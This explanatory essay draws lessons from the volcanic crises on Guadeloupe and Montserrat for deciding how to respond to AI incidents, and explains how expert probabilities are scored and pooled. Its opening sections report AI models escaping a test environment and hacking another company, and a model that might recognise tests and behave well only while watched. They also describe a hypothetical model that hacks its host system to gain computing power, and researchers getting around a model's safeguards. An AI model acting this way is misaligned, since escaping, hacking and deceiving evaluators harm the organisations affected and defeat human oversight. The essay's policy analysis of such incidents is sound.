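# Fast expert judgment in an AI incident: lessons from volcanic crises

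## What has to be decided when a model raises an alarm?

AI developers sometimes learn that one of their models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT, has done something harmful or could do so. A few people at the company, and sometimes in government, then have hours or days to decide whether to leave the model as it is, limit it, replace it, stop work on it or withdraw it from users, usually before they fully understand the finding. Volcanic crises require similar decisions. When a volcano starts to shake and people live below it, somebody has to estimate how likely an eruption is, and somebody has to decide whether to evacuate, long before the evidence is complete. Over several decades, volcanologists have developed formal ways to collect and combine expert judgments during such a crisis, and some of what they learned may help people decide what to do about an AI model.

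Waiting for better evidence is risky because software can do a lot of damage quickly. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper on what developers should do when a released model turns out to be dangerous, gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. Some damage is also permanent, since closing a person's account does not get back the design of a new pathogen that a model has already sent them.

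Acting on an alarm is also certain to cause some harm, while the harm it is meant to prevent is only possible. Other companies build products on a model, and those products may stop working when the model does. The developer loses income and perhaps customers. If the alarm turns out to be mistaken, people will probably have less patience with the next one.

### Incidents and capability discoveries

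Two kinds of finding can force the decision. One is an incident, in which the model has already done something. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The other is a capability discovery, in which nothing has happened yet but tests show what the model could do. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, describes one. After a few days of tests on Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, the company concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. "Critical" is a capability threshold, a degree of dangerous ability that the developer sets in advance and that requires stronger safeguards. Roughly, a model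 at this level could attack well-defended systems without human help.

The difference matters because an incident and a capability discovery leave different things unknown. After an incident, people know that something went wrong, but they may not know why, whether it is still going on, or whether other models would do the same. After a capability discovery, the harm is hypothetical, and the assessment depends on how well the tests predict behaviour in the world. O'Brien and colleagues list several reasons why tests before release can miss a danger: the tools are immature, some risks appear only when a model meets other systems or determined attackers, and a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. People can also make a model more capable after release, for example by connecting it to new tools, so a capability may be discovered in a model that has been in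 use for months.

There is often more time after a capability discovery, at least if the model is still inside the company. OpenAI took another 25 days, until September 1, to gather more evidence and conclude in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. But on August 7 it was already pausing internal work with Astra that fell short of its new security requirements.

Some alarms don't fit neatly into either kind. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released, and had got it to identify software vulnerabilities. This was a discovery about the model's abilities, but the model was already in public use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the finding showed any special danger, arguing that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

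### The options, from mildest to strongest

The possible responses to an alarm range from more monitoring, through restriction, rollback to an older version and a pause in training, to full withdrawal. Much of this list comes from a paper that O'Brien and colleagues wrote at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adapting the way cybersecurity teams respond to break-ins. They listed five things a developer can do to a released model: restrict particular users, limit how often anyone can use the model, remove or filter some of its abilities, forbid some uses, and shut it down. The first four are grouped here as restriction. The paper treats monitoring as a stage of the process and rollback as a fallback for customers, and it doesn't list a pause in training because it concerns released models. It predates the cases of 2025 and 2026, so O'Brien and colleagues had to invent their worked examples.

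More monitoring leaves the model in use and adds people or software to watch it. A developer that already has detectors can extend them quickly and remove them just as easily. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Most of the burden falls on the developer, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that staff can develop "alert fatigue", in which people who see too many false alerts stop treating any of them as emergencies. Monitoring doesn't prevent harm by itself, but it makes someone more likely to notice harm in time to take one of the stronger steps.

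Restriction leaves the model in use but limits who may use it or what it may do. Blocking suspected abusers is one of the fastest steps, according to an article in Tech Policy Press (2024), and a cap on the number of requests can give the developer time for analysis. Filters take longer if the developer has to train new ones. Anthropic announced a new filter for Fable 5 eighteen days after the government intervened. A developer can lift any of these limits later, though in one scenario that O'Brien and colleagues describe, this takes several months. These limits mainly hurt users, including many who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic acknowledged that its new filter would block more harmless requests during ordinary programming work. To protect the most vulnerable customers, a developer can keep a list of approved users, such as emergency services, who keep access when others lose it.

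With a rollback, the developer replaces the current model with an earlier version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one from April 2025, after an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. Late on a Sunday night, the company changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. A rollback is easy to reverse, since the developer still has the newer version, but users lose whatever the update had improved, and products that relied on its features may break. The larger difficulty is that a rollback works only if the older version is safe. If the fault comes from the model's abilities rather than a recent change, several earlier versions may share it.

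A pause stops the training, testing or use of a model while people examine the finding. It can take effect almost at once. OpenAI stopped its research models from running code or using tools with internet access immediately after the Hugging Face incident, and later stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Under its current rule, when the monitoring system raises an alert of the highest priority, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. The rule favours stopping when staff are unsure, which seems sensible because a pause is easy to reverse. Restarting still takes longer than stopping. OpenAI had to check its research workloads one by one, and on August 18 its largest planned training run was still on hold. When the model is unreleased, nearly all of the burden falls on the developer, whose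 research is delayed and who falls behind competitors.

Full withdrawal takes the model away from everyone, and it too can be very fast. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21pm on June 12, and the company announced the same day that it was disabling Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5, for all customers. Access returned on July 1. Withdrawal is therefore reversible unless the developer deletes the model, but customers who have moved to a competitor may not come back. O'Brien and colleagues think that in some industries a sudden shutdown could itself cause deaths. They also note that the well-known shutdowns of the time came early. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either.

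A full shutdown can be faster than a targeted restriction, which requires the developer to know whom or what to target. Early in a crisis, the developer may not know. The order of June 12 covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so a partial restriction became a full withdrawal. *Deployment corrections* describes a similar problem in one of its scenarios. In the middle of the night, a model starts to return answers unrelated to its users' questions. An automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers, and by five in the morning the team on duty believes that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader follows a written plan and shuts the model down completely, because the problem is large and nobody knows its cause. Tests later show that the model itself hacked the system to get more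 computing power.

All of these steps except monitoring depend on the developer still controlling access to the model. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or if someone has stolen them, other people can run copies that the developer can't pause or roll back.

Researchers agree much less on when to use each option than on what the options are. O'Brien and colleagues recommend setting triggers in advance, with a low bar for gentle responses such as filters and a high bar for shutdown. Two years later, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should set off an emergency response. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published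 safety policies, criticises one policy for promising to "pause development when necessary" without specifying what would trigger the pause. In July 2026, the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* was still proposing that organisations develop playbooks for such incidents.

Past cases give limited guidance. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries on AI incidents from three public databases and categorised what organisations had done or promised in response, according to media reports. They left it to later work to establish whether those responses took place or reduced the harm.

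### Asking experts how likely the harm is

The choice among these options depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Nobody can look up the likelihood, so the people in charge have to ask experts. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for doing this. The organisers ask several experts precisely worded questions, and each expert gives a probability or an estimate and says how uncertain it is.

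Suppose a school has planned a sports day in an open field. At eight in the morning, the head teacher asks three colleagues who know the local weather how likely a thunderstorm is before three o'clock, and has each of them write down a number before hearing the others. This is a small elicitation. One colleague writes 30%, meaning that she expects a storm as strongly as she would expect to draw a red ball, without looking, from a bag of 30 red balls and 70 white ones. Her number is a degree of belief rather than a count of how often it storms on that afternoon, which will happen only once. Treating probability this way lets people put a number on something that has never happened before.

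The school could also fly a green, yellow or red flag at the gate, so that parents do not have to interpret percentages. The flag is an alert level, a public step on a fixed scale that describes current conditions. The head teacher still has to decide whether the races go ahead. It is a false alarm if she cancels and the sky stays clear, and a missed alarm if she goes ahead and lightning strikes the field. With the same information, being more cautious will give her fewer missed alarms but more false ones, and being less cautious will do the reverse.

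The colleague thought a dry afternoon more likely than a storm, so one dry afternoon does not prove her wrong. Telling a good forecaster from a bad one requires a series of answers, so some elicitation methods score experts on questions whose answers the organisers already know.

### Why a volcanic crisis has the same shape

Magma under a restless volcano may be rising or it may have stalled, and volcanologists have to infer which from small earthquakes, swelling of the ground and changes in the escaping gas. The same signals can come before an eruption or fade over some months. AI developers are in a similar position. They can inspect every number inside a model but cannot yet reliably work out from those numbers what the model will do, so they rely on tests and records of its behaviour, both of which can mislead.

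Disasters are also rare in both fields. A volcano may go centuries between large eruptions, so the scientists on duty have often never seen it erupt. But a false alarm does harm too. Evacuated families lose income and schooling, farmers leave their animals, and people who evacuated for nothing may refuse to leave the next time.

Responsibilities are also divided similarly in volcanic crises and AI incidents, at least on paper. Volcanologists advise and, in many countries, set the alert level. The US Geological Survey, for instance, uses four levels (normal, advisory, watch and warning). Civil officials then decide whether to evacuate, weighing matters outside a volcanologist's expertise, such as how many buses there are or what closing a harbour would cost. In an AI company, the researchers who test a model estimate the danger, and executives or a government decide what to do about it.

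Two main differences limit the comparison between AI incidents and volcanic crises. A developer makes the model, earns money from it and can switch it off, but nobody makes or owns a volcano or can stop it from erupting. Evacuating people also doesn't affect whether the volcano erupts, so they usually find out whether the alarm was false, while pausing a model can prevent the harm that would have shown the alarm was justified.

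## What did volcanologists learn from the crises on Guadeloupe and Montserrat?

In August 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe, a French island in the Caribbean, moved more than 70,000 people away from a volcano called La Soufrière. The large eruption they feared never came, and their scientific advisers quarrelled in public about whether it had ever been likely. When a volcano on Montserrat, a nearby British island, began to erupt in 1995, volcanologists adopted a formal procedure for advising the government, partly because of what had happened on Guadeloupe. The two crises therefore allow a comparison of expert advice with and without such a procedure, though only a loose one, because the volcanoes behaved very differently.

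### The quarrel on Guadeloupe

La Soufrière last had a major eruption of fresh magma in about 1530. Since then, it had mostly produced steam explosions, in which hot rock heats underground water until it bursts out, carrying old rock and ash. These are most dangerous near the summit, but an eruption of fresh magma could have destroyed the towns below. Montagne Pelée, on Martinique, had killed nearly 30,000 people in 1902. Many of those involved in the 1976 crisis had that disaster in mind and expected any violent blast to come at the start of an eruption, when it would be too late to evacuate.

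*Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) reconstructs the crisis almost day by day. Instruments near the volcano recorded 607 small earthquakes in March 1976, compared with about 15 in a normal month. An explosion on July 8 took everyone by surprise, and about 25,000 people fled before anyone told them to. Two days later the prefect, who represented the French government on the island, asked them to go back to normal life. But the number of earthquakes kept rising, to nearly 6,000 in August.

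Haroun Tazieff, who headed the volcano observatories of the Institut de Physique du Globe in Paris, arrived in mid-July. He thought that no magma was involved and that clear signs would precede anything worse. Other scientists disagreed, and on July 26 he left for Ecuador. On August 10 John Tomblin, a scientist from Trinidad whom the prefect had invited, estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and a 50% chance that magma, if present, would cause a large eruption. Together, these estimates imply about a one-in-eight chance of a large eruption.

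Two days later some scientists reported that fresh glass made up 40% of a sample of the ash. Glass forms when new magma cools quickly, so the report suggested that magma was close to the surface. Robert Brousse, who led the government's scientific committee, now agreed with Tomblin and with Michel Feuillard, the head of the local observatory, that an eruption could be imminent. On August 15 the three told officials that the process was irreversible. The prefect ordered everyone out of a zone where 73,600 people lived. Many had already left, and the last 40,000 to leave were out by nine that evening, without injuries. About 2,000 refused to go.

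After that, people on both sides spoke with more certainty than the evidence allowed. Brousse expected an explosion of 30 megatons, and the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000. Tazieff returned on August 29 and contradicted Brousse. An explosion at the summit injured Tazieff on August 30, and on August 31 he still said people could work in the zone during the day without immediate risk.

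The report of fresh glass was wrong. In September the Los Alamos National Laboratory found none in the ash of July 8, and later work traced the fragments to pumice from the eruption of about 1530. Tazieff attacked the Paris institute over the error, and on October 27 its scientific board dismissed him from his post. The prefect let people back in stages and ended the evacuation on December 15, four months after it began, though some people stayed away longer. La Soufrière produced 26 steam explosions, the last in March 1977, but no fresh magma, and nobody died.

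The evacuation cost about $342 million at 1976 exchange rates, not counting uninsured belongings or farm animals. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) describes the lasting harm to Basse-Terre, the administrative capital. The evacuation reinforced an existing plan to move the banana port from there to the larger city of Pointe-à-Pitre, and helped to ruin Basse-Terre's economy. Many people there still believe that the authorities exaggerated the danger for political reasons. The scientists' quarrel probably made this distrust worse, because a few confident experts offered the public competing "truths" instead of explaining what nobody knew. But the island had older grievances against its government, and it's hard to say how much of the distrust came from the science.

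### Rebuilding the forecast 30 years later

Hincks and colleagues built a Bayesian network to work out what conclusions a careful reading of the evidence would have supported in 1976. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which boxes represent uncertain conditions and arrows show which ones influence others. Some conditions are hidden, such as whether magma is rising. Others are things people could observe then, such as the number of earthquakes or the presence of glass in the ash. Each arrow has probabilities attached, such as the chance of detecting sulphur dioxide if magma is rising and the chance if it is not. Once a user enters the observations, software calculates the probability of each hidden condition, and from those the probability of an eruption in the next three months.

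There were too few records to estimate those probabilities, so the organisers held an expert elicitation. Seven volcanologists met in Bristol on November 28 and 29, 2007, and answered 62 questions. For each question, they gave a central estimate and a range that they thought was 90% likely to contain the true value. The organisers combined the answers, giving each expert equal weight.

According to the facilitator's notes, *A Bayesian Belief Network for a retrospective analysis* (2007), the signals available in 1976 were generally weak evidence about the state of the volcano. For example, the group put the chance of detecting sulphur dioxide at 69% if magma was rising and 50% if it was not. They also thought that magma that had entered the reservoir deep under the volcano had only about a 10% chance of rising further within three months. In 100 such cases, magma would rise in 10, and scientists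 would detect the gas in about 7 of those. They would also detect it in 45 of the other 90. Only 7 of the 52 cases with gas would therefore involve rising magma, so detecting the gas raises the probability from 10% to about 13%.

Fresh glass would have been much stronger evidence. The group put the chance of finding it at 79% if magma was rising and 16% if it was not. By the same calculation, magma would be rising in 8 of the 22 cases where fresh glass was found, or just over a third. The scientists' mistaken observation would therefore have deserved considerable weight if it had been correct. These calculations use only the central estimates, and the experts' ranges were very wide. Their combined range for the chance that magma would rise was 0.14% to 67%.

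Earthquakes were the most informative signal. The group estimated that a high rate of earthquakes was more than 50 times as likely when magma was entering the reservoir as when it was not, so most scientists in 1976 were probably right that magma was involved. The evidence on whether it would reach the surface was weak.

The experts also disagreed with one another. Four thought shallow earthquakes were likely if magma had disturbed the groundwater but was not rising, while three were much more doubtful. The facilitator noted that the combined central estimate on a question about ground tilt matched none of the experts' views.

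Hincks and colleagues used a network to calculate probabilities from the observations of August 31, 1976: about 40% for an eruption of fresh magma, 50% for no eruption, and about 10% for a steam explosion. The network did badly on steam explosions, as nine more occurred by mid-November. They explain that it did not account for the earlier explosions, which should have made another seem more likely.

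There are other reasons to treat the 40% with caution. The false report of glass pushed the figure up, although the people in charge in 1976 relied on the same report. The experts in Bristol knew how the crisis had ended and admitted that they could not fully judge it as if it were still 1976. Hincks and colleagues describe their elicitation as "rather perfunctory" and think some of the probabilities may be too high.

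### Was the evacuation a mistake?

The evacuation looks reasonable given what the prefect knew on August 15. Tomblin had estimated one chance in eight before the glass report, and that was already a serious danger with more than 70,000 people living in the zone, so the case for evacuating doesn't depend on the reconstructed 40%. An international committee of scientists endorsed the decision in November 1976, in the same week that it recommended sending people home. Hincks and colleagues call it "rational and defensible". On this view, the authorities made a sound decision and were lucky that the volcano stayed quiet, although the evacuation left people without their income.

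The advice behind the decision is much harder to defend. A single misidentified sample had a decisive influence, and a second laboratory's contrary result took about five weeks to reach the prefect. If somebody had checked the ash within a few days, the prefect might still have ordered the evacuation, but perhaps a shorter one. Hincks and colleagues also find that the evidence did not justify the very definite views on either side. Tazieff was right that no large eruption was coming, and right about the glass, but nobody in July 1976 had good enough evidence to be as sure as he was. The evidence did not support the prefect's figure of 1 in 10,000 either.

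Whether the evacuation should have lasted as long as it did is harder to judge. By September 20 the prefect had heard that the glass was not fresh, yet people could not enter the town of Basse-Terre freely until late October. But an official scientific report of September 15 had warned that major events were still likely within weeks or months, and the reconstructed probability of an eruption stayed high until the end of November. The prefect also had political reasons for caution, because the French president had visited in May and asked for a policy of zero risk.

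### A formal procedure on Montserrat

About 12,000 people lived on Montserrat when the Soufrière Hills volcano began to erupt in July 1995. Lava piled up over the vent in a steep dome, and parts of the dome repeatedly collapsed into pyroclastic flows, which are fast avalanches of hot gas, ash and rock. On June 25, 1997, one of these flows killed 19 people inside the area the authorities had closed. Eruptions destroyed the main town, Plymouth, and by 2014 the population had fallen to just over 4,000.

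Everyone on Montserrat agreed that magma had reached the surface, but the scientists still had to estimate how large the next collapse or explosion would be, where it would go and how long the eruption would last. In his lecture slides, *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013), Willy Aspinall, who helped run the expert elicitations on Montserrat, gives the experience of Guadeloupe as the reason for using a formal procedure. Officials also had to compare different ways of protecting people, and they couldn't do that with phrases such as "unlikely event". The eruption went on for years, which gave the scientists time to try a method that no one had used in a volcanic crisis before. They ran short elicitations in 1995 and 1996 and produced the first comprehensive risk assessment in December 1997.

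*Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) describes who gave the advice on Montserrat. The British government, which was responsible for the islanders' safety, appointed a Risk Assessment Panel and replaced it in 2003 with a Scientific Advisory Committee. The members were mostly senior academic scientists, and volcanologists from the Caribbean, Britain and the United States took part in the early work. They normally met every six months. The staff of the Montserrat Volcano Observatory monitored the volcano daily and recommended changes to the island's alert level. The Governor could order an evacuation. Aspinall and Wadge think that separating the panel from the observatory worked well, because it brought in people with long experience who were not absorbed in the daily monitoring.

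At the meeting in December 1997, the scientists began each topic with an open debate, so that everyone had heard the same evidence before answering. To estimate how long the eruption would last, for example, they could compare it with 167 similar eruptions around the world, which had lasted five years on average, and with those on other Caribbean volcanoes, which had lasted between two and four. (The eruption continued, with long breaks, until 2010.) The organisers split large questions into smaller ones that were easier to answer, and sent some topics to specialists, whose conclusions the whole group then discussed.

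After the debate, each scientist answered individually. The organisers combined the answers, rather than asking the group to agree on a figure, using software that gave more weight to people who had done well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers already knew. If the answers to a question were far apart, the group could discuss it and answer again. Sometimes people had understood the question differently or had missed part of an argument. A second discussion could narrow the disagreement or harden it, and the organisers accepted either result. When time ran short, they went back to ordinary discussion.

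The hardest questions concerned very large eruptions, such as one 100 times as intense as the largest so far. As far as anyone knew, Montserrat had never had one. Around the world there is about one every 25 years among some 1,500 volcanoes, or one per volcano every 37,500 years. But many of the scientists thought that this volcano was too small and its magma of the wrong kind, so the average was a poor guide. None of them would call such an eruption impossible, because any volcano's first very large eruption has no precedent. The resulting probability depended heavily on opinion. AI experts are in a similar position when asked about a harm that no model has yet caused, except that they don't have 1,500 comparable cases to start from.

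The panel's probabilities then went into a computer simulation that estimated how many people would die if the population lived in different parts of the island. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory published the results in a companion report. They covered the next six months and compared four arrangements:

| Where people live | People who would have to move | Chance of at least one death | Chance of at least ten deaths |
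|---|---|---|---|
| Where they lived in December 1997 | 0 | 9–13% | 1.0–1.5% |
| Nobody in the two most dangerous areas | 134 | 0.35–0.5% | 0.26–0.35% |
| Everyone in the two safest areas | 753 | 0.18–0.22% | 0.10% |
| Everyone in the safest area | 3,001 | 0.12–0.15% | 0.04% |

Moving 134 people would have cut the chance of any death by a factor of about 25. Moving another 600 or so would have halved the remaining risk. Estimates like these are much more useful to a governor than a statement that the volcano is dangerous, and the prefect on Guadeloupe had nothing like them. The figures were less decisive for the worst disasters, because a very large explosion could reach well beyond the closed area, and the uncertainty was wide enough that the first two arrangements were hard to tell apart.

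### How good were the forecasts?

Aspinall and Wadge tested 110 of the panel's probabilities against what happened. In a typical question, the panel had to estimate how likely it was that the next significant development within a year would be the return of flowing lava. On one occasion the combined answer was 34%, with a range from 6% to 66%.

They used the Brier score from weather forecasting, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The Brier Skill Score compares this with the score of a simple reference forecast and is positive when the experts did better. Aspinall's slides report positive results for 84 of the 110 forecasts, or 76%. Of the 75 forecasts about threats to life, 61 were positive, which is 81%, although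 Aspinall and Wadge give 83%. Aspinall and Wadge add that no hazard took the scientists by surprise or exceeded the range of sizes they had considered. Some of the forecasts that did not beat the reference concerned important threats to life, which Aspinall takes as a sign that the experts were being cautious.

This is a respectable record, and few groups of expert advisers have published anything like it, but the test was easy. Aspinall and Wadge describe the reference forecast only as "uninformed". If that meant an even chance, an expert would beat it just by being on the right side of 50%, which isn't hard when most of the events are rare. The forecasts also concerned a single volcano, and people who had worked on the assessments scored them. Most importantly, nobody compared the results with what the same scientists would have said after an ordinary discussion, so the record doesn't show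 that the formal procedure improved their forecasts. Most of the forecasts looked a year ahead, so they are weak evidence about judgments people have to make within hours.

It is also unclear how much the advice changed what the government did. Most decisions about the closed areas fitted the panel's estimates, but Aspinall and Wadge could trace few, if any, to a particular piece of advice. The authorities never formally told the panel why they had moved a boundary. Still, the volcano has killed nobody since June 1997. Several later pyroclastic flows travelled further towards the populated areas, and Aspinall and Wadge think these flows could easily have hurt people if the authorities had not updated the restrictions.

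### What the numbers leave out

Amy Donovan and Clive Oppenheimer, geographers at the University of Cambridge, studied how scientists and officials worked together on Montserrat. In *Modelling risk and risking models* (Donovan and Oppenheimer, 2015), they argue that risk assessments mix science with policy more than they appear to. A computer model can estimate how far a pyroclastic flow might travel, but someone still has to draw a line on a map, and a family's house insurance may depend on which side they live on. Politics also affects how scientists frame their reports. A percentage or a boundary can look purely scientific even though it includes choices about what to count and how much risk to accept.

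The Montserrat assessments involved such choices. They measured risk almost entirely as the chance of death or injury and gave little attention to lost homes and businesses, so moving people looked better than it might have in a fuller account. The 1997 report also classed a 1 in 5,000 yearly risk of death as "low", following a medical scale on which influenza carries the same risk, but residents might reasonably have disagreed with that label.

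Donovan, Oppenheimer and their colleague Michael Bravo had made related points in a 2012 paper, and Aspinall responded the same year in *Comment on "Social studies of volcanology"*. He defended formal elicitation partly because it records how scientists reached their assessment, which matters if someone later takes them to court. Donovan, Oppenheimer and Bravo largely agreed in *Reply to comment from W.P. Aspinall*. They accepted that the method makes advice more objective and accountable and measures at least some of the uncertainty, but they maintained that it is still subjective because it relies on personal judgment. They didn't regard this as a fault, since it lets experts use experience and intuition that no instrument can supply.

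The two sides disagree less than they might appear to. As Aspinall argued, recording each expert's probabilities makes the advice easier to check. But that record doesn't show why the organisers chose those questions or left out some losses, and a later reviewer could judge those choices only if someone had also written down the reasons.

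## How are experts' probabilities collected, scored and combined?

The software that combined the scientists' answers on Montserrat used the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s. It weights each expert by two scores from the seed questions: calibration, which is how closely the expert's stated uncertainty matches how often the truth falls within their ranges, and informativeness, which is how narrow those ranges are. Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, recalls that he and a colleague proposed the method for volcanic crises in 1994, a year before the Montserrat eruption began. Scoring experts takes time, so it matters how much the scores improve the result. The volcanologists who met in Bristol to reconsider the Guadeloupe crisis did not use scores.

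### Seed questions and percentiles

The organisers write two sets of questions. The decision depends on the answers to the target questions, which nobody knows yet. The seed questions come from the same field, and the organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer seed questions whose answers haven't been published yet. If experts must forecast how many European children will be unvaccinated in 2030, for example, the organisers could ask them in November about figures the World Health Organization will publish in December. This is rarely possible, so organisers usually use obscure or confidential data from the same field, or data from a neighbouring one. Seed questions should make experts reason about uncertainty rather than recall facts, and should have the same format as the target questions.

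*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from an elicitation on food poisoning at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The organisers told 48 experts that inspectors had tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef in 2016, and asked how many contained *Salmonella*. The answer was 200, but the experts only needed to give a sensible range.

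Each expert answers with three numbers: the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first number, an equal chance of being above or below the second (the median), and a 5% chance of being above the third. An expert might answer 50, 250 and 900 to the question about beef. These numbers divide all possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert has in effect given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, from lowest to highest.

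The experts answer separately, although the facilitator may first lead a discussion to clear up ambiguous wording. The standard software handles only quantities, such as a distance or a number of days. Cooke also designed a version for yes-or-no events, but few people have used it, and it needs many more seed questions to give reliable scores.

### The calibration score

After the experts have answered, the organisers count how many of the true answers fell in each expert's four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the truths should be in the first interval, 45% in the second, and so on. The organisers measure the mismatch with this statistic:

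T = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in interval i, and pᵢ is the share that should have fallen there (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05). The symbol ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ is the sum over the four intervals. An empty interval contributes zero. T is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they differ more.

Suppose Expert A answers ten seed questions, and the truths fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the four intervals. Then

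T = 20 × [0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05)] = 0.89

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. Organisers look it up in a standard table of the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A's score is about 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. A score of 1 would require 4.5 true values to fall in a single interval, which is impossible.

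Expert B's ten true values fall 4, 1, 2 and 3 across the four intervals. This gives a T of 21.1 and a score of about 0.0001, so a well-calibrated expert would do this badly only about once in 10,000 attempts. B is badly overconfident, since seven of the ten true values fell outside B's 90% ranges when only about one should have.

A third expert, C, gets 1, 6, 2 and 1, so T is 2.98 and the score is 0.39. That is less than half of A's score, but it doesn't show that C is worse. Hanea and Nane describe two experts with the same scores as A and C who gave identical answers, except that on four questions the lower-scoring expert's median was exactly right. The formula counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the interval below it, so the better guesses reduced the score. Hanea and Nane conclude that both experts are well calibrated, and that scores are useful mainly for separating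 experts like these from experts like B. The chi-square table is also a poor approximation with only ten questions.

### Informativeness and weights

An expert can get a respectable calibration score by giving ranges so wide that they are useless. If all ten truths fell inside the ranges, five on each side of the medians, the score would still be 0.55. The Classical Model therefore also scores how concentrated each expert's answers are. For one question the informativeness score is

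I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the fraction of the range of plausible answers that interval i covers. The organisers set this range by taking the smallest one that includes every expert's percentiles (and the true answer, for a seed question) and extending it by 10% at each end. An expert's overall score is the average of their scores on the seed questions.

For a question about a percentage, where the range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55 for informativeness, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.1. These scores don't depend on the true value, so an expert whose answers are completely wrong can still score very high.

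The expert's weight is the product of the two scores:

wₑ = Cₑ × Iₑ if Cₑ ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

Cₑ is expert e's calibration score, Iₑ is the same expert's informativeness and α is a cut-off. The organisers then divide each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 100%. Suppose that A, B and C have informativeness scores of 1.0, 2.0 and 1.4, and that there is no cut-off yet:

| Expert | Truths in the four intervals | T | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
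|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 60% |
| B | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 21.1 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | 0.0002 | 0.01% |
| C | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 | 1.4 | 0.55 | 40% |

B's answers are the most informative of the three but have almost no influence. This is typical because calibration scores vary far more than informativeness scores. Across the 33 panels studied in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), the highest calibration score in a panel was on average 890,000 times the lowest. Hanea and Nane report that informativeness ranged only from 0.25 to 3.81 among 322 experts in older studies. In practice, informativeness mostly matters between experts who are about equally well calibrated.

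To choose the cut-off, the organisers try each possibility. With three experts, they can keep everyone, drop B, or keep only A. Each time, they combine the remaining experts' answers to the seed questions and score the result as if it came from another expert. They then use the cut-off that gives the highest product of the two scores. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) explains that the formula has a cut-off so that experts get their best score in the long run only by stating what they really believe, which removes the incentive to shade an answer to gain influence.

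Analysts often score informativeness separately for each question, a variation called item weights. Experts who know less about one topic can then give a wider range and lose influence on that question only.

### Pooling the answers

Pooling means combining several experts' probabilities into one, and the Classical Model does it with a weighted average:

P = Σ wₑ Pₑ

Pₑ is the probability that expert e gives to some outcome, and wₑ is now the expert's share of the total weight. Suppose the target question is how far the next pyroclastic flow will travel, and officials want to know the chance that it will pass a village four kilometres away. A answers 1, 2 and 5 kilometres. The method spreads probability evenly between neighbouring percentiles, so a third of the 45% that A puts between 2 and 5 kilometres, or 15%, is beyond the village. Adding the 5% that A puts beyond 5 kilometres gives a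 20% chance that the flow will pass the village. C's answers of 3, 4 and 6 kilometres give a 50% chance, and B's answers of 4, 5 and 6 give 95%.

With the weights in the table, the pooled probability is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50%, or 32%. If all three experts had equal weight, it would be 55%, a difference that could affect whether officials evacuate the village.

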